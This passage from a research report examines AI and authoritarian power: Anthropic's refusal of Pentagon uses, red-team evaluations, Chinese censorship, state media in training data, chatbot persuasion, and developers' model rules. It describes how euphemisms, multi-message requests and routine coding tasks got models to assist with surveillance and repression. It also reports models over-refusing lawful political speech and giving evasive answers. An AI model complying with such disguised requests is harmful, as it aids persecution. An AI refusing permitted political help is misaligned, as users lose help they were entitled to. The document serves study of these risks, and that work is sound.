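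Katsas ended by acknowledging the fears that an overly restricted AI might shut down during an operation and that an unrestricted one might invent targets. He left it to the President and the Secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, by the same panel or by the full court. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request. The prediction is based on only three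 major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive.

### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic refused and survived, though it says the refusal cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A smaller company might have given in or never raised the subject.

The refusal has done little to restrict the Pentagon. Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. According to MeriTalk, the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to them by June, and Michael said OpenAI's and Google's models were going onto classified networks with little disruption. Similarly, when Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops to Tiananmen Square, his army went without him.

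Only a few companies can build models this capable. If they all refused to allow the same two uses, the Pentagon would have to accept an older model or build its own. But each company gains by allowing those uses when the others refuse, because it can take their contracts, and the September ruling has made the consequences of refusing worse.

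## Experiments on AI models and surveys of expert and public opinion

Anyone can test a restriction that a company has trained into a model by asking the model to break it. In 2026 several groups asked leading models to help with censorship, surveillance and propaganda. How often the models complied depended heavily on the wording of the request.

### Whether models will do a dictator's work

In March 2026, the political scientist Andrew Hall tested five AI models on 138 scenarios for *The Dictatorship Eval*. He based the scenarios on the methods of past authoritarian governments and included some in which a company abuses its power. At the easiest of six levels, he made the request openly. At harder levels, he used euphemisms, spread the request over several messages or put it in a document. At the hardest, he gave the model a program that was plainly meant for repression and asked for a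 routine change to the code.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every open request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When Hall asked for a change to existing code, all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 refused to build a facial recognition system to identify protest organisers, but it fixed a bug in a social credit database without asking what it was for.

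The coding result matters most because a government would have no reason to announce its purpose, and much of the work on a surveillance system is ordinary programming. If a model refused one change in a hundred, a programmer could make that change by hand. Human programmers can also work on a small part of a system without knowing what it does, but they talk to colleagues, and some talk to journalists.

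Hall used other AI models to score the answers and had not yet checked a sample against human judgement. The five models he tested are now out of date. He reports in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Anthropic now trains and evaluates Claude on his scenarios and that its scores have improved. Training on a test makes the score less informative, so he wants new scenarios that developers haven't seen. Not every developer has followed Anthropic. Live in the Future's blog post *The Alignment Tax*, a weak source, gives the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro a resistance score of only 11.7%.

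Models will also help with propaganda aimed at other countries. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models from eight providers, drawing on more than 2,100 real operations linked to authoritarian states. Most of the models helped at least some of the time, and some invented details that made their output more harmful than the original claim.

A government that runs its own chatbot can give it undisguised instructions through the system prompt, which the model receives before a user types anything. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) tested 17 models from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States, and found that a simple authoritarian system prompt made 15 of them promote more authoritarian views. Without the prompt, the models often gave authoritarian answers to psychological questionnaires but gave them much less often in realistic tasks.

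That gap is a reason for caution about a finding in *Testing the Authoritarian Bias of LLMs* (Jin, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) that up to half of the political figures models named as role models were authoritarian. A model asked about a country that has had few elected leaders has few non-authoritarian leaders to name.

### What Chinese models refuse

The best comparison of Chinese and American models changes only the place names in a request. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place. The models refused this share of the English versions:

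| | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four Chinese models** | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| **Four American models** | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi, for example, explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city but referred the user to official channels when asked about Chinese cities.

Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors leave up a good deal of harsh criticism but delete posts that could lead people to organise. The Chinese models followed a similar pattern. They refused 60% of requests for help with organising people and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54% of requests for help with organising even when it was in support of the government.

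The models were less discriminating than the censors, though, and refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests, three of the four could tell such criticism from organising about 95% of the time, so misclassification alone doesn't explain the refusals. A likely reason is that a developer risks punishment for allowing too much and gains nothing by allowing criticism, whereas the state can learn from complaints what is going wrong. If chatbots suppress more than the rulers want, they will worsen the shortage of honest information that Caplan described.

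When asked in Chinese, the models were more likely to give a vague or redirected answer than to refuse. Such answers made up 23% of their replies to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Users may not notice this kind of censorship. It is also harder to measure than the deletion of posts, which researchers can find and count, because only the person who asked sees a chatbot's evasive answer.

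These results don't prove that Chinese regulation caused the difference. Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models are especially likely to refuse harmful political requests, compared with equally harmful requests of other kinds. They found a gap of 18 percentage points, but this could easily be due to chance, since about 17 of the 70 possible ways of dividing the eight models into two groups of four gave a gap at least as large.

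American models also refused nearly a quarter of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, found something similar on a wider scale in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for flyers and poems criticising governments around the world. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about countries that don't.

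The Oversight Board sent the requests from Australia, where the repressive laws don't apply. Gemini 3 Pro still declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, on the grounds that it could not violate the law against insulting him. The Board used only a few prompts and couldn't determine the cause, which might be the training text, deliberate rules or a general caution about putting users at risk. If the cause is caution, governments that punish their critics also make foreign chatbots somewhat less likely to help people criticise them.

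Some of the censorship seems to be in the models themselves. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government. Running such a model on a home computer avoids the keyword filters but doesn't remove this pattern.

More capable models are not necessarily less censored. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty, and all six Chinese models failed. DeepSeek R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, scored zero out of ten in Chinese, while its simpler predecessor scored five. R1's written reasoning included an instruction to convey the official position accurately. The paper concludes that better reasoning comes with more thorough censorship, but one pair of models is too little evidence to establish that.

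### State media in the training data

A government can also influence foreign models without contacting their developers, because the models learn from text on the web. In "State media control influences large language models", published in *Nature* in 2026, Hannah Waight and colleagues found material from state-controlled media in the training data of AI models. When they trained an open model further on Chinese state media, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial models also answered questions about them more favourably in Chinese than in English.

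The effect is probably strongest in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembled 118 million state media articles in 114 languages and searched for state media in the web data that developers use. State media made up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur data. A Uyghur speaker trying to avoid the Chinese government's account of Xinjiang might therefore still get some of it from a model built in California.

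Developers can filter such text out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda, partly by using a list of websites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. They argue that Russian law suppresses other views, so ordinary Russian text on some subjects is one-sided too. Filtering can't supply the articles that censored writers never published. It also gives someone else the power to decide what counts as propaganda, in this case partly a government regulator.

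### Chatbots that change people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) is the largest study of political persuasion by chatbots. In it, 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots that were trying to change their minds. The study covered 19 models and 707 issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions increased it by as much as 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the person made less difference.

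Chatbots were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence, or with claims that sounded factual. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the chatbots' claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. The most persuasive version moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but about 30% of its claims were inaccurate, roughly double the average.

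This trade-off would restrain an honest campaigner much more than a tyrant. In an open society, opponents can expose false claims, and a chatbot with a reputation for lying may lose its users. Where the state licenses every chatbot and controls the press, making a false claim carries little risk.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was better than human experts at persuading people in written conversation. Hackenburg and three colleagues have also reported that AI can persuade people to take political action, which matters more to a ruler than a change in stated opinion. A state could give every citizen a chatbot and so reach far more people than it could with human experts, who can each hold only a few conversations at a time.

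However, the participants in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics. Chen and Yang's students in Beijing had free access to uncensored news and mostly ignored it, and people might ignore a propaganda chatbot too. A ruler would do better to put the persuasion into an assistant that people already use for homework or shopping. Nobody has shown how well that would work over several years on people who know that the state controls the assistant.

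### Written rules against seizing power

Two leading developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and Anthropic uses its document to train Claude. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) argue, like Davidson and his co-authors, that AI could replace the many people whose cooperation an illegitimate seizure of power has always needed. They therefore want Claude to see itself as one of the many hands a seizure would need, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks.

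Claude is supposed to judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether someone gained it through a fair process, whether courts or elections can still check it, and whether its holder acts openly. In the most extreme cases, Claude is supposed to follow an absolute rule instead of weighing these factors. A commentary from the University of Oxford quotes this rule, which forbids helping anyone "seize unprecedented and illegitimate degrees of absolute societal, military, or economic control". It also notes that Claude's constitution never mentions human rights by name, although the 2023 version referred to the UN's Universal Declaration.

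A rule that applies only to absolute control leaves a lot to judgement, since most tyrannies begin with something smaller. Hall's results show a second difficulty. Claude refused all the requests he made openly, as the rule would require, but usually did the coding tasks because it didn't connect them with their purpose.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the red lines, which include a ban on using the models for persecution or mass surveillance, are unchanged. Under a new part, the model should support human oversight, including attempts to correct it or shut it down. If the model thinks a user is making a mistake, it should warn them but leave the decision to them.

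In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also says it does not want AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". But a model that is faithful to human intent has to follow particular people's intent, and the Model Spec gives OpenAI the highest authority, then the companies that build products on its models, then the users. A police force that builds a product would rank above the citizens who use it, so the red lines would have to protect those citizens. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

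### Retraining the model, and refusing the government

The most serious objection to these rules is that whoever controls a model can retrain it. Hall argues that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's restrictions, and that tests on the public version wouldn't reveal that they had done so. He therefore thinks the real limits must come from outside the model.

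The companies' own safety policies make this harder to solve. Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to accept correction, because a model with bad values that resisted correction could be catastrophic. But a model that accepts correction will also let a rogue company, or a government that has taken one over, remove the good values that help protect against misuse.

The rules still have some value. Anyone trying to retrain a model in secret would need help from at least a few engineers, who would know they were breaking a published promise. The rules also apply to most customers, including government agencies that have no access to the training process. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* says it is extremely unclear how far Claude may go if the people controlling it are illegitimate, which is when the answer would matter most.

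A model that reliably refused its government would raise a different problem. Hall describes two objections. The same request might be legitimate administration or part of a system of repression, depending on facts unavailable to the model, and voters didn't choose the company that trained it. The Pentagon made a similar complaint about Anthropic. The Chinese general who refused to lead his troops to Tiananmen Square in 1989 decided only for himself and went to prison for it. A company that trains a model to refuse decides for every copy, and its executives may suffer nothing worse than a lost contract.

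A general rule against concentrated power could also block worthwhile uses of it. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that the constitution focuses on the dangers of centralised power and largely dismisses those of weak states that can't cooperate. If Bostrom is right that some technologies would require a global authority, a model trained to distrust such an authority might refuse to help build the only institution that could enforce a ban on them.

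### What experts expect

Surveys show how many informed people take seriously the possibility that governments will pervert AI, though they can't settle whether it will happen. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in January 2024 by the research group AI Impacts, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Of those asked, 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 86% for false information. These figures aren't forecasts, since a person can be very concerned about something unlikely.

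AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, says that 1,580 researchers gave usable answers, after nearly 20,000 invitations and a response rate of about 10%. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The question isn't a good measure of the risk of tyranny, because respondents may have disagreed about whether it covered a dictator with obedient machines, under whom most people would lose their power but one person would have a great deal of it.

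In a newer but much smaller survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, most thought the major risks came from how people would use AI and how its spread would affect society. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about ten points even if they were a random sample, which they probably weren't.

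*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their three greatest concerns for the next five years from a list of 24. The centralisation of power came second, chosen by 23.5%. This is nearly twice the 12.5% expected if they had chosen at random, but it is not a consensus. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that the experts gave it more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even if people took cost-effective precautions. Their definition of catastrophe included losses of $100 billion, which would be far less severe than a permanent tyranny.

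Power could also move away from governments. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, almost all the foreign policy experts agreed that governments were failing to keep up with AI and that AI companies were already gaining power relative to them.

The most precise forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a panel in May and June 2026 and asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are authoritarian. The median expert expected little change overall, but gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them if AI progress was rapid. This doesn't conflict with Caplan's 5% estimate, which was for a much more extreme outcome, a world government lasting a thousand years.

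The same experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Restricting one release would fall far short of blocking the technology.

### What the public wants

Polls show strong support for controlling AI, but support for a ban depends on the alternatives offered. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reported in 2025 that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept the technology if it were proven safe.

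AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that they preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative was no rules, they preferred a temporary ban by 63% to 17%. They also preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, which President Trump ordered in June, by 65% to 22%. Both organisations campaign for stricter rules and wrote their own questions.

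Voters' opposition to data centres may also be weaker than it looks. The AI Policy Institute found that support for banning a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% when voters could choose safety standards instead.

Pollsters pay less attention to government surveillance than to superintelligence. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that 83% of American local officials expected AI to increase surveillance, but its surveys date from 2022 and 2023. A University of Maryland survey, which comes closer to the question of obedient soldiers, found that 74% of Americans favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, down from 81% in 2024. Respondents had first read arguments for and against the treaty, including that enemies might build such weapons anyway.

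### How good the forecasts have been

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd (2026) checked a range of AI forecasts against 18 months of events. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic.

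The least accurate forecast came from the December 2024 survey that also produced the 10% estimate of extinction or disempowerment. The median researcher expected that AI would not solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which would be 28 years early. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

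These misses are correlated, because everyone who expected the slower trend of earlier years to return was wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together. Todd has in effect found one large mistake by forecasters. It still matters here because the panel's 25% figure for democracies applies only if progress is rapid, and people who have repeatedly underestimated progress have probably underestimated how likely rapid progress is.

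Forecasters did better on the consequences of AI than on its capabilities. Most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Someone could therefore be badly wrong about what AI can do but roughly right about how quickly it changes a country. Whether a democracy survives also depends on how quickly AI changes a country, but political effects could come sooner than economic ones, because a government can order its police to use a new tool, while an economy has to wait for thousands of companies to adopt it.
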